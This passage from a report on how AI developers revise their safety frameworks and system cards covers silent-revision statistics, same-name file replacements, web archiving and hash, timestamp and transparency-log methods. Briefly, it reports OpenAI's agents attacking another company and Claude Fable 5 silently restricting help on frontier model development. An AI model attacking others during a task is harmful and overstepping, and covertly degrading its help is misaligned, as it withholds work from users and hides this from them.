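Even so, the zero is a little generous. The redline has fifteen marked passages, six of them purely editorial, and readers have to work out which ones matter. No text from Anthropic gives the direction of two of the five changes. If Zhu held redlines to the same standard as changelogs, those two would arguably count as partially announced, making the strict rate 40%. A redline is still the best of the four forms for an archivist, who can check it mechanically against the two versions.

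xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published no account of any of its four revisions. Its silent revision rate is therefore undefined, and a ranking by that rate would omit the developer that explained least. The four revisions contain 88 material changes. One of them replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, with a general statement about acceptable risk. If all 88 counted as silent, the overall rates would rise to 71% strict and 43% lenient.

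Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosts the document, so the public cannot check the changelog against them unless somebody saved copies.

### Do developers announce good news more readily?

On the strict reading, Zhu finds that 70% of weakenings are silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings are silent more often in seven of the eight revisions that have an account.

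The finding depends on how partial announcements are counted. If they count as announcements, the gap nearly vanishes, with developers silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. But developers were less likely to make clear what had happened when they weakened a document. They fully announced 30% of weakenings and 48% of strengthenings.

The statistical support is moderate. In Zhu's test, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large is about one in 45, but the test assumes that all the changes are independent. Zhu rejects that assumption when comparing forms of account, because changes in the same revision tend to resemble one another, and the same objection applies here. Counting whole revisions instead of individual changes avoids the problem and gives a probability of about one in 28, the same as getting seven or more heads in eight tosses of a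 fair coin. Several revisions also contain very few strengthenings. OpenAI's has only two, so its 50% represents a single change.

Two ideas from sociology offer competing explanations. Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger described how specialisation keeps each part of an organisation from seeing the whole. If so, the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest, and changes that weaken the document would be no more likely to be left out than others. The other idea is that organisations display one thing and do another, and so describe what they add more fully than what they loosen. Zhu thinks the figures fit this second idea better, but does not claim that anyone intended to conceal anything.

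The pattern could also have a more mundane explanation. A new safeguard is usually a single named item, which is easy to list. Loosening a policy often involves many small deletions on one theme, which a writer will naturally summarize with a phrase such as "less prescriptive requirements". This difference would produce the same pattern and would also explain why it disappears under the lenient reading.

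### How far to trust the figures

A silent revision rate depends on hundreds of judgements about wording. Language models made the earlier judgements, starting with a first pass by a Claude model, and Zhu alone made the final ones, using a codebook Zhu wrote. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45, which led to one correction. Every quotation in the data matches the source text, but some may still be coded wrongly.

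As a further check, the same model repeated the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes. These runs used "partially announced" far more often than Zhu had, so Zhu reviewed all 249 disputed rows, had new instances of the model recode them blind, and revised the results again. The strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, although the documents were the same. The lenient rate's published interval of 26 to 35% allows for chance variation between changes but not for differences in how coders apply the categories.

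Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a tentative conclusion usually requires 0.667. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% with the models' codes and 58% with Zhu's.

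No second person coded anything independently. The models used for coding all came from Anthropic, whose two traced revisions account for 165 of the 392 material changes. Without those revisions the strict rate would be 66%, so the headline result doesn't depend on them. Still, using a coder from another company would have removed an obvious objection.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If Alder's old framework had promised outside testing separately for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, dropping the outside laboratory would have counted as three silent changes instead of one. Alder's strict rate would have risen from 75% to 83% and its lenient rate from 50% to 67%, even though its conduct and changelog would have been the same. When Zhu counted by section, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, Zhu's strict rate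 fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Counting a section as silent only when more than half of its changes were silent gives a strict rate of 58%.

On a cautious reading, developers fail to properly describe between half and two thirds of the material changes to their frameworks. The share they don't mention at all is much less certain. Zhu had no comparison with other industries, so nobody can tell from this study whether AI developers are unusually bad at describing changes. Zhu has released the files and coding sheet, so sceptical readers can recode the disputed rows.

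### Files replaced under the same name

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file at the same address, or under the same version label, without giving it a new identifier. As a result, two people who cite "version 1.1" may have read different texts.

Most of the replacements were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname in one and added a page noting a fixed link in another. Microsoft repaired broken text. OpenAI changed some punctuation and removed a duplicate passage. Anthropic's two replacements concerned a hyperlink and a line in the table of contents.

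Meta's replacement of version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which Zhu dates to 28 March 2025, is the exception, as it contains both of the passages that Zhu considers material. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that only matched existing frontier capabilities. In the condition for withholding a model, it replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario". Meta published no account of either change. Because both files were version 1.1, someone who quoted the February file accurately could look wrong to anyone who checked the quotation in April.

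Two replacements that Zhu classes as immaterial might still matter to an outsider. xAI replaced its August 2025 framework two days after the first file's date and removed "AISI", the abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the list of organisations that, according to the original text, had helped it identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu probably excludes this change because the sentence describes past work and contains no commitment. But a journalist would want to know why xAI stopped naming, without explanation, a public body it had credited with helping on a safeguard.

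In the other case, Magic, a developer of coding models, changed the evidence in its July 2024 policy but not the commitment. The policy justified its 50% threshold with other companies' results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Magic replaced those results with scores from newer models and a different test period, and kept the threshold at 50%.

A program can detect all nine replacements by comparing hashes, but this comparison can't distinguish a corrected surname from a narrower policy, so somebody still has to read both texts. The non-profit Midas Project publishes a log of such edits, including unannounced ones, in its AI Policy Watchtower.

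### Revised system cards

Zhu leaves out system cards because they describe a model at one moment instead of setting standing rules, so the rates above don't apply to them. Developers do revise system cards, though, and some explain their changes more fully than others.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and changed the model's system card the next day. A dated note in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI updated the card to add information about safeguards for its programming interface (API). *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) explains that the model had just become available through the API, with extra safeguards. The explanation is sensible and the note is easy to find, but the note doesn't identify the new passages. A reader therefore needs the 23 April text to see what OpenAI added and whether it changed anything else.

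ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial monitoring service, flagged a later update to the web page for the same card on 9 September. According to its automated summary, OpenAI had only swapped links to related publications beside the card, a change unrelated to safety. Such summaries need checking against the captures from before and after the update, but an archive that treated every changed page as a changed claim would raise many false alarms.

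Anthropic puts a changelog at the front of its system cards. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, an entry dated 24 November admits an error about ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic had reported that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but the training data also included the public test puzzles. Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on puzzles that the model had not trained on.

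Small corrections can also affect what a score means. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after the date on the document, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. Tokens are fragments of text, and a token budget limits how many a model can read and write while working on a task.

System cards can contain commitments too. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that on 10 February the company changed a reference to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 into "all future frontier models". Under Zhu's rules, adding "frontier" would be a material weakening because it narrows the scope. Anthropic says the new wording matches the commitment as the Opus 4.5 card originally stated it. If so, the change corrected a misquotation and did not weaken the commitment. A saved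 copy of the older card would show whether the original wording included "frontier".

The Opus 4.6 card also shows that a changelog only helps a reader who has the latest copy. The card's changelog runs to 17 February, when Anthropic updated a reported score. In an earlier copy, which Anthropic hosts at a different address, the changelog stops at 10 February. A reader who follows an old link to that copy won't see that the score was later updated.

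A developer can also make a card obsolete by changing the product. The card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that certain restrictions on requests about developing frontier language models would "not be visible to the user". Researchers objected that Anthropic could be giving them worse help without telling them. Futurism reported that the company then told Wired it would make the restrictions visible, and apologised for having "made the wrong trade-off". From then on, the original card described a practice that Anthropic had publicly abandoned. An archivist who saves the card should also save Anthropic's statement to Wired.

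## What counts as a faithful copy of a web page

The reliability of a comparison between two versions of a web page depends on how faithful the copies are. Web pages are hard to copy because a browser usually builds each one from many files and may request some of them only after the page has appeared on the screen. A faithful copy needs to contain what the server sent for each file, and it should let a later reader see the page roughly as a visitor saw it. These aims can conflict because an archive usually has to alter some files to display them.

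### From request to replay

Suppose a web archive captures Alder Labs' launch page for Heron 2, using a program that works like an ordinary browser.

1. The program sends Alder's server a request for the page's address. The request includes headers, short lines that identify the software and the formats it prefers. The server can choose its reply accordingly, so an archive may receive a different page from the one a customer gets.
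2. The server returns a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page), response headers that describe the file, and the file itself. For a web page this is usually an HTML file, which contains text and layout instructions.
3. The HTML lists the addresses of images, style sheets and scripts, and the program requests each of them separately.
4. The scripts run. They can add or remove text and request more data, such as the figures for a chart. Some of these requests go out only when a reader scrolls down or opens a tab.
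5. The program writes the requests and responses to a WARC file, the standard format for web archives.
6. The archivist can package the WARC file with an index and a list of pages as a WACZ file, which is easier to share.
7. When someone wants to see the page, replay software takes the responses out of the WARC file and sends them to the reader's browser, which runs the scripts again.

*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues) cites a median of 76 requests for a desktop web page in 2022. A program that doesn't run scripts will miss any file whose address a script produces. Large archives also put the addresses they find into a queue, so the parts of a page can arrive at different times. In one Internet Archive capture from June 2018, the logo arrived three minutes after the HTML.

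### Inside a WARC file

*The WARC Format 1.0* is a specification from the IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and other archives, including the Internet Archive. It defines a WARC file as a series of records. A response record contains the headers and file the server sent, and a linked request record contains what the archiving program asked for. Each record gives the date and time the capture began and can include the server's IP address. The date comes from the archivist's own software, so it is not independent evidence of when the capture took place.

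A record can also include two hashes. The block digest covers the headers and the file, while the payload digest covers only the file. Servers normally put the current time in their headers, so two captures of an unchanged file will usually have different block digests and the same payload digest. Both hashes are optional and the format doesn't recommend an algorithm, so an archivist should check what the software records.

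If a file is the same as in an earlier capture, the archive can save space by storing a revisit record, a short entry that refers to the earlier capture and omits the file. A journalist who is given only the newer WARC file may therefore receive a page with parts missing.

Webrecorder, a project that develops archiving software, publishes the WACZ specification as a draft with no official standing. A WACZ file is a ZIP file with a fixed set of folders that hold one or more WARC files, an index, a list of pages and a manifest with the size and hash of every file. The draft also recommends including a file with a hash of the manifest. If someone changes one digit in a WARC file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and correcting the manifest changes the manifest's hash. An archivist can therefore keep or publish that one hash to check the whole package for changes.

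A WACZ file also works without a specialised server. A browser can fetch only the parts it needs for one page, so an archivist can put the file on ordinary web storage or send it by email. A companion draft, Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification*, describes how the maker can sign the manifest. The signature identifies who made or observed the capture, but doesn't prove that Alder's server sent the page.

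### Screenshots, saved pages and PDFs

Most people save web pages in something simpler than a WARC file, and the table compares the usual choices. It lists PDFs that a reader prints from a browser separately from those the developer publishes, because the two are quite different as evidence.

| Copy | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | How the page looked on one screen, including any charts | No server response, hidden text or working links |
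| Saved HTML file | The wording, in a form that software can search | Images and data may be missing, and the browser may have altered the file |
| PDF printed from a browser | The wording and approximate layout in one file | The browser creates a new file, and may rearrange the page or leave parts out |
| PDF published by the developer | The exact document, which other people's downloads can confirm | It covers only that document, not the page around it |
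| WARC file | Which address returned which files, with headers and the archive's stated time | It contains only what the program requested, and needs special software to display |

A WARC file is much more complete than copies in the other formats, but it isn't especially hard to forge, so it needs outside evidence of time and origin as much as they do.

A screenshot is still worth keeping beside the WARC file. In ten years' time, replay software may fail or display a chart incorrectly, and the archivist can then compare the result with the screenshot. For a system card published as a PDF, the best evidence is the original file. Saving it again through a browser's print function creates a different file with a different hash, even if every word is the same.

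### Why a replayed page changes its hash

Outsiders usually cannot download the WARC files of a large public archive, so they see only what the replay software sends them. It would be useful if they could hash that output today, hash it again next year and treat any difference as a warning.

Aturban and colleagues tested this idea on 16,627 captures of 3,698 pages from 17 public archives. They replayed every capture 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019. For each replay they hashed the contents and address of every file, along with headers that should not change, and combined the results into one value. They left out the archives' banners and used unmodified text where an archive offered it, which removed the most predictable differences.

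| Result over 39 replays | Captures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same hash every time | 1,920 | 11.55% |
| Between 2 and 38 different hashes | 12,037 | 72.39% |
| A different hash every time | 2,670 | 16.06% |

About 40% of the captures had produced a different hash by the second replay, within two days of the start. That share then grew more slowly. On average, about a third of the captures changed between consecutive replays.

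The causes are more useful than the exact percentages, which describe the sample rather than a typical archived page. Aturban, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Collecting 16K archived web pages from 17 public web archives*, took no more than 1,600 captures from any archive so that the largest would not dominate. The replays are also several years old, and archives have updated their software since.

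The most frequent cause was a change in the set of files that made up the page. One page, for example, had three correct hashes because a script chose at random among three header images. This cause ranked first partly because the researchers recorded only one cause for each comparison and looked for this one first.

Some changes came from the archives. An image missing on 17 November 2017 appeared the next day because the researchers' own request had prompted the Internet Archive to fetch it from the live web. Another archive used an outside service that disguises email addresses to deter spam, which changed the HTML of any page containing an address. Software upgrades, incomplete downloads and servers that failed to reply also produced new hashes.

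A hash can also stay stable because the archive preserved less of the page. Of the 1,920 captures that never changed, 587 came from one archive whose pages were easier to hash because it saves little or no JavaScript, the language of most web scripts.

A changed replay hash is therefore almost worthless as evidence of tampering, and a real alteration could easily go unnoticed among the harmless changes. Using several archives doesn't solve this if each displays the page differently. Nelson, one of the researchers, points out that a person with two archives can never be sure which is right.

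### Pages assembled from different dates

Some replay errors are more serious than a changed hash because they show the reader the wrong content. If an archive has no copy of one of a page's files from when the page was captured, its software substitutes the capture closest in time, which may be seconds or years away.

Aturban and colleagues found a case in which even the main HTML file changed. In November 2017 an archive returned a page it had captured on 28 August 2008. Six weeks later it redirected the same request to a capture from 2 November 2009, which had different content. A careful reader could notice the new date in the address bar, but the address bar doesn't change when the archive substitutes an image or a data file inside the page.

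The gap makes the copy wrong only if the content changed in that time. A logo that stayed the same for ten years can be copied from any of those years, but a chart that updates constantly may be out of date after a few seconds. The problem seems to be common. A 2015 paper on it by Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel is titled *Only one out of five archived web pages existed as presented*.

A page can also display badly even though the archive captured it properly. For about four years the Wayback Machine could not fully replay CNN's front page as captured after 1 November 2016, because the page's scripts did not work at the archive's address. The archive had the necessary files, and an upgrade to its replay software fixed the problem. An archivist who finds a benchmark table missing from a replayed page should therefore check the stored files before concluding that the table is lost.

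### When live content reaches an archived page

In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed that outsiders could sometimes change how a page looked in the Wayback Machine without touching its stored files. Aturban and colleagues describe three weaknesses that allowed this. Some archived pages still loaded content from the live web, so whoever controlled that content could affect how the page looked. Material embedded from another company's site could have more control over the archived page than over the original, because the archive served both from its own address. If the archive had never captured one of a page's files, whoever owned that file's address could publish a new file there for the archive to collect.

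Live or missing files are a particular problem in a benchmark dispute because a developer usually controls the addresses from which its pages load charts and data. If the March capture of Alder's page lacks a file, Alder may be able to influence what appears in its place.

The Internet Archive responded by adding a Content-Security-Policy header, which limits the reader's browser to files from approved addresses. This blocks much live content, but Aturban and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some could still get through, at the Internet Archive and elsewhere. The header also can't exclude a misleading file that the archive captured later, because it comes from an approved address.

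A reader can guard against these errors by checking the content and capture date of each important file separately. Many archives, including the Wayback Machine, return a capture without the usual alterations if the reader adds "id_" after the date in its address. However, some archives offer no unmodified copies, and a few return an altered page even when someone requests an unmodified one.

### Publishing hashes in several archives

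Hashing works much better on one unmodified file than on a whole replayed page. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to check captures against hashes kept outside the archive that holds them. It tests two methods, Atomic and Block, on 1,000 captures from the Internet Archive.

In the Atomic method, each capture has its own manifest, a small file containing the capture's address and date, two hashes and the commands that produced them. The researchers published the manifest on their own server and then submitted it to four web archives. To check a capture, anyone can download it again, recalculate the hashes and compare them with those in the archived manifests. A manifest in the same archive as the page doesn't count as independent. A copy in Archive-It wouldn't count for a page in the Wayback Machine either, because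 the Internet Archive established both.

The Block method compresses many manifests, 100 in this test, into one file. Each block also contains the hash of the previous one, so an altered block no longer matches the hash in the next block.

| Measure | Atomic | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Archives that received copies | 4 | 2 |
| Files submitted in one round | 4,000 | 20 |
| Total size of the records | 1,156,657 bytes | 176,128 bytes |
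| Average time to verify a capture | 6.65 seconds | 1.49 seconds |

Block was 4.46 times faster than Atomic, but only the Atomic check included downloading copies of the manifest from other archives. One of those archives, WebCite, took an average of 4.55 seconds to return a manifest, which may account for much of the difference.

Speed also matters less than what a checker can do if the researchers' server disappears. A checker can find an Atomic manifest through the capture's own address in any archive that has a copy. With Block, the checker must first get the whole series of blocks and then search it. Atomic therefore seems better for a few contested launch posts, and Block for an archive that captures hundreds of pages a day.

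All 1,000 captures passed the check, although the hashes of most pages in the replay study changed. The main reason for the difference is that these manifests cover only the unmodified HTML. A page would still pass if someone altered one of its images or data files.

### A new hash without a new claim

Hashes can also mislead people who monitor live pages for changes. ConductAtlas recorded a new version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card page between 2 and 4 September 2026, a few days before the update described above. The two versions have different hashes but contain the same statements about GPT-5.5. They differ in the page furniture, meaning the menus, banners and related links around a document.

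The page ends with a list of three recent OpenAI posts under "Keep reading". When OpenAI published a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the overview went to the top of the list and the oldest post dropped off the end. The service rated the change as low severity. According to its summary, however, OpenAI had removed two links, including one to a post about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. The summary listed "removing references to specific prior security incidents" as a practical effect.

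The service's own comparison shows the Hugging Face link in both texts, one place lower in the newer list, so there was no deletion to report. The mistake seems to come from how the software divides text into sentences. In the older version, an error message about a video ended with a full stop, which split the list in two. The newer version lacked that message, so the software treated the list as one long sentence and marked the second half of the old list as deleted.

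A monitor watching the same page could also miss a real change. The version that ConductAtlas compared has only about ten sentences and a link labelled "Read the System Card". OpenAI could rewrite the linked card without changing the page, so an archivist should capture and compare the card as well.

### Hash the bytes, compare the text

Hashes can't separate important changes from trivial ones, so extracted text is better for monitoring. Software can ignore menus and footers and show a reader the sentences that differ. Extracted text is poor evidence by itself, however, because it depends on the extraction program. An archivist should therefore hash the raw bytes for evidence, compare extracted text to find changes, and keep both the bytes and the text. If a comparison turns out to be wrong, someone can repeat it from the original bytes with better software.

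Even the term "raw bytes" needs a definition, because servers often compress a file before sending it and different capture programs request different kinds of compression. Two archives can therefore store the same page with different payload digests. It is sensible to hash both the response as received and the decompressed file, and to label each hash. The second hash allows comparison with other people's copies.

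A chart drawn by a script is a good test of the rule. Suppose Alder's HTML contains the heading "Coding benchmark" and a footnote about the harness, but no score. A script fetches the score from a separate data file and draws it as a bar. The file contains 81 in March, and Alder changes it to 74 in May without editing the HTML.

| What the archivist compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Hash of the HTML | Identical, so the change is missed |
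| Text extracted from the HTML | Identical, so the change is missed |
| Screenshots | The bar is shorter, though the exact score may not be visible |
| Hash of the data file | Different, with no indication of what changed |
| Values in the data file | 81 became 74 |

The rule fails if the archivist applies it only to the HTML, and the resulting archive can even provide false evidence. If an archive saved the HTML in March but first captured the data file in May, replay software may draw a bar of 74 under a banner with the March date. Alder could then cite the archive to support its claim that the score was always 74.

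When a page loads a chart's data from a separate file, the archivist has to hash every response, including that file, and extract text from the data as well as from the page. Some data files contain the time the server created them, so their hashes change at every visit. Comparing only the scores and labels avoids a daily false alarm. If the chart appears only after a reader clicks a tab, a person or script has to click that tab during the capture, or the browser may never request the data.

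The HTML is still necessary because a data file might contain only "H2: 81". The heading in the HTML identifies the benchmark, and the footnote names the harness Alder used.

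## Hashes, timestamps and public logs

An archivist who has hashed every response behind a page can check years later that the files still match their hashes. But if Alder Labs accuses the archive of inventing the 81% for Heron 2, an outsider needs to be able to confirm what the archive held in March.

### What a hash can prove

SHA-256, the hash function behind most of the systems in this field, turns a file of any size into a value of 32 bytes. A secure hash function has three properties:

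- Preimage resistance. Someone who has only the hash cannot find a file that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance. Someone who has a file cannot find a different file with the same hash.
- Collision resistance. Nobody can find two different files with the same hash, even with a free choice of both.

"Cannot" means that every known method would take far too long. An attacker who tries one file after another would need around 2^256 attempts to match a given SHA-256 hash. Finding a collision, which is any two files with the same hash, takes about 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits. It takes fewer attempts because each new file may match any earlier one.

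Second-preimage resistance protects an archive against an intruder, who would have to make a false page with the same hash as the real one. The archive also needs collision resistance in case the file's own author is dishonest. If Alder could prepare two versions of a system card with the same hash, one giving 81% and the other 74%, it could publish the first and later claim to have published the second. This is a practical risk with the older SHA-1 function. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. Web archives have long used SHA-1 for the digests in their WARC files, so an archivist should calculate a SHA-256 hash as well.

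A hash stored in the same archive as the file can reveal accidental damage, such as from a failing disk or an interrupted copy, but it offers almost no protection against the archive's own staff, who can replace the hash along with the file. A signature from the archive doesn't help if a dishonest employee can use the signing key. The archive therefore has to send a copy of the hash elsewhere before anyone has a reason to alter the file.

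### Merkle trees

An archive that captures thousands of files a day cannot practically send out every hash separately. A Merkle tree combines any number of hashes into a single value, the root, and still lets a reader check one file without having the others.

The following toy function shows how this works:

H(a, b) = (3a + 5b + 7) mod 101

"Mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose four captures have the hashes 12, 34, 56 and 78, which are the leaves of the tree. The archivist combines them in pairs, then combines the two results.

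| Inputs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 34 | 213 mod 101 | 11 |
| 56 and 78 | 565 mod 101 | 60 |
| 11 and 60 | 340 mod 101 | 37, the root |

The archivist gives an outsider only the root, 37. If somebody later alters the third capture so that its hash becomes 57, the second pair gives 63 instead of 60, and the root becomes 52. The outsider can detect the change because the new root doesn't match 37.

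To prove that 56 was in the tree, the archivist supplies two numbers, 78 and 11, and says which side each goes on. The reader calculates H(56, 78) = 60 and then H(11, 60) = 37, which matches the root. The reader doesn't need to see 12 or 34.

The toy function is insecure. Replacing 56 and 78 with 61 and 75 also gives 60, so a forger could change both captures without affecting the root. Another weakness is that a list with only two leaves, 11 and 60, has the same root as the list of four. Real systems prevent this second problem by adding one marker to each leaf and a different marker to each pair before hashing.

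Proofs stay small because each level of the tree halves the number of values. A tree with a million entries has about 20 levels, so a proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 640 bytes. Without the tree, a reader would have to download all million hashes, or 32 megabytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof.

### Trusted timestamps

The archivist still needs someone to receive the root, or the hash of a single file, and confirm the date. One option is a timestamp authority, a service that signs statements about when it received a hash. Adams (2001), in *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual format, which engineers know as RFC 3161. It works as follows:

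1. The archivist's computer sends the hash to the authority, which never sees the file.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number. It can also state how accurate the time is.
3. The authority signs all of this and returns it as a token.
4. A reader who wants to check the file hashes it again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and verifies the signature with the authority's public key.

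A reader has to trust the authority's honesty and its ability to protect its signing key. A dishonest authority could sign a false date, and a thief with the key could backdate any number of tokens. An archivist can reduce the risk by getting tokens from two unconnected authorities. Adams notes that an organisation might run an authority for internal use, but an archive that timestamps its own captures has no outside party vouching for the dates.

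*Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better for RFC 3161 timestamps. Not every authority follows that policy, and the accuracy field in the token is optional, so the archivist should check what accuracy the chosen service promises. Even one-minute accuracy would have been enough to distinguish the captures of OpenAI's Astra post at 3:11 and 5:20 p.m.

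Several timestamping authorities issue tokens for free. "Qualified" services under EU law usually charge, but EU courts presume that their dates are accurate, which may justify the price for a capture likely to be used in a lawsuit.

### Anchoring in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps, a free system that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd introduced in 2016, uses Bitcoin to avoid relying on one company's clock and key. Bitcoin is a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers. Specialists called miners add a block of new transactions about every ten minutes, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. Adding a block takes a great deal of computation, which miners do for a reward.

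The archivist's program sends a hash to several calendar servers run by volunteers. Each server combines the hashes from all its users in a Merkle tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. Once a miner includes the transaction in a block, the archivist downloads the path from the hash to that block and stores it with the file. A reader can then check the date with a copy of Bitcoin's block headers, even if the calendar servers have closed.

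A calendar server can lose a hash but cannot backdate one, because earlier blocks would not contain the root. To insert the root into an earlier block, a forger would have to redo the computation for that block and every later one, faster than all the honest miners together were adding new blocks. The reader therefore has to trust that nobody controls that much computing power, and needs a genuine copy of the block headers.

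Bitcoin timestamps are imprecise because miners fill in the time themselves. Bitcoin's rules require only that it be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, and computers on the network reject a block that is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. A calendar server may also wait several hours before sending a transaction, to save on fees. An anchor is therefore good evidence of the day but not of the hour. It would show that Alder's 81% existed in March, but the Astra captures from 2:23 and 5:20 p.m. could have ended up in the same block.

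Anchoring is free for the archivist because the calendar's operator pays the transaction fee. The fee is the same whether the tree contains one hash or a million.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log gives readers a list of everything an archive has recorded. Timestamp authorities and Bitcoin anchors can date a hash, but they don't provide such a list.

The best-known public logs were a response to a weakness in web security. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority, and if an authority issues a false certificate, someone may be able to impersonate a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162, 2021) describes public logs that anyone can audit and check for suspicious certificates. It formally replaces RFC 6962, although working logs mostly use the older design or a newer file-based one. An archive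 can copy the method but cannot submit its captures to these logs, because they accept only certificates.

A log's operator adds each new entry to the end of a numbered list and uses the entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree. At regular intervals, the operator signs a checkpoint that gives the number of entries and the tree's current root. Readers can then ask for two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof, like the pair 78 and 11 in the toy tree, shows that an entry is in the list. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which three hashes prove that an entry is in a log of 20. In Certificate Transparency, the operator can first sign a promise to include an entry. Laurie and colleagues treat a later failure to produce the proof as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

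A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the toy log grows from four captures to six, and the new hashes are 90 and 21. They combine to H(90, 21) = 79, and the new root is H(37, 79) = 8. A reader who kept the old root, 37, needs only the number 79 to calculate the new root and compare it with the operator's.

If the operator had secretly changed 56 to 57, the old part of the tree would have the root 52, and the new root would be H(52, 79) = 53. The reader would still calculate 8, and the mismatch would reveal the change. With the toy function, the operator could cheat by sending 88 instead of 79, since H(37, 88) is also 53, but finding such a number for SHA-256 is infeasible.

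The proof is this short because the old list had four entries, which form a complete branch of the new tree. Other lengths need more hashes, since the reader has to rebuild the old root as well as the new one. In an example from Steele and colleagues, six hashes are enough to prove that a log grew from 20 entries to 104 without any change to the first 20.

Readers don't have to trust a log's operator to preserve old entries if someone has kept an earlier checkpoint, but they must trust the operator's clock unless the entry also has a timestamp from elsewhere. Submitting entries to a public log is usually free, but an archive that runs its own log has to pay for servers and maintenance.

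Public entries also help people detect misuse of their names. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that software maintainers can monitor a log and get an alert when an unexpected version of their package appears. An archive could watch for captures that someone else signed with its key. Alder could watch for new captures of its pages and dispute a false one within days, while its own server records are still available.

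### Sigstore and SCITT in 2026

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, runs a public log called Rekor. Rekor accepts a signed hash of any file, so an archivist can already use it for captures. If the archivist signs in with an email address instead of using a long-term key, the address will stay in the log permanently.

In October 2025, Sigstore released a new version of its public log, Rekor, that is cheaper to run. *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new log no longer signs timestamps, so users have to get them from a separate authority, such as the one Sigstore has set up. The new log also has no search index. Sigstore plans to open a new log from time to time, freeze the previous one and eventually shut it down. It therefore tells users to save the inclusion proof with the file when they submit an entry.

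Sigstore had intended to make version 2 the default, but according to its *rekor evolution*, version 1 will remain the default on the public service for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to users' software, and the move to new signature methods will soon require further changes. Users can still choose version 2, and NVIDIA already uses it for one of its own tools, as NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes. Either version is adequate for an archivist who saves the proofs and gets a separate timestamp.

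Sigstore aims to keep the public log available 99.5% of the time, which allows for about 44 hours of downtime a year. OpenAI changed its Astra figures within two hours, and an outage during a model launch could delay an entry for longer than that. A timestamp from a second service would cover the outage.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a more general design from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. By the end of June 2026, the IETF had published SCITT's main document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. It describes how an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.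 A reader can verify the receipt offline.

The examples given for this design are limited to software, but it also suits web archives. The archive would be the issuer, and its statement might be "we received a file with this hash from this address at this time". If a file is too large or too sensitive to send, the statement can include only its hash. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes the interface for these services and was close to publication in August 2026. It shows a sample entry with a file's hash, type and web address, which is most of what an archive would record.

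SCITT is a set of standards, not a running service, so an archive would have to find a suitable log or operate one. Birkholz and colleagues warn that registering a statement proves only who issued it. The log would accept a capture that a dishonest archive had invented. Entries may also be logged in a different order from the one in which the issuer signed them, so an archive that submits captures in batches should put the capture time in each statement and timestamp the statement promptly.

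### Witnesses and split views

Consistency proofs alone can't expose a log operator who shows different lists to different people, which engineers call a split view, or equivocation. Suppose the operator keeps one list in which Alder's capture shows 81% and another in which it shows 74%. The operator gives the first list to a journalist and the second to Alder's lawyers, and adds new entries to both. Because neither list ever loses an entry, both sides will receive valid consistency proofs for years. They will discover the fraud only if they compare roots.

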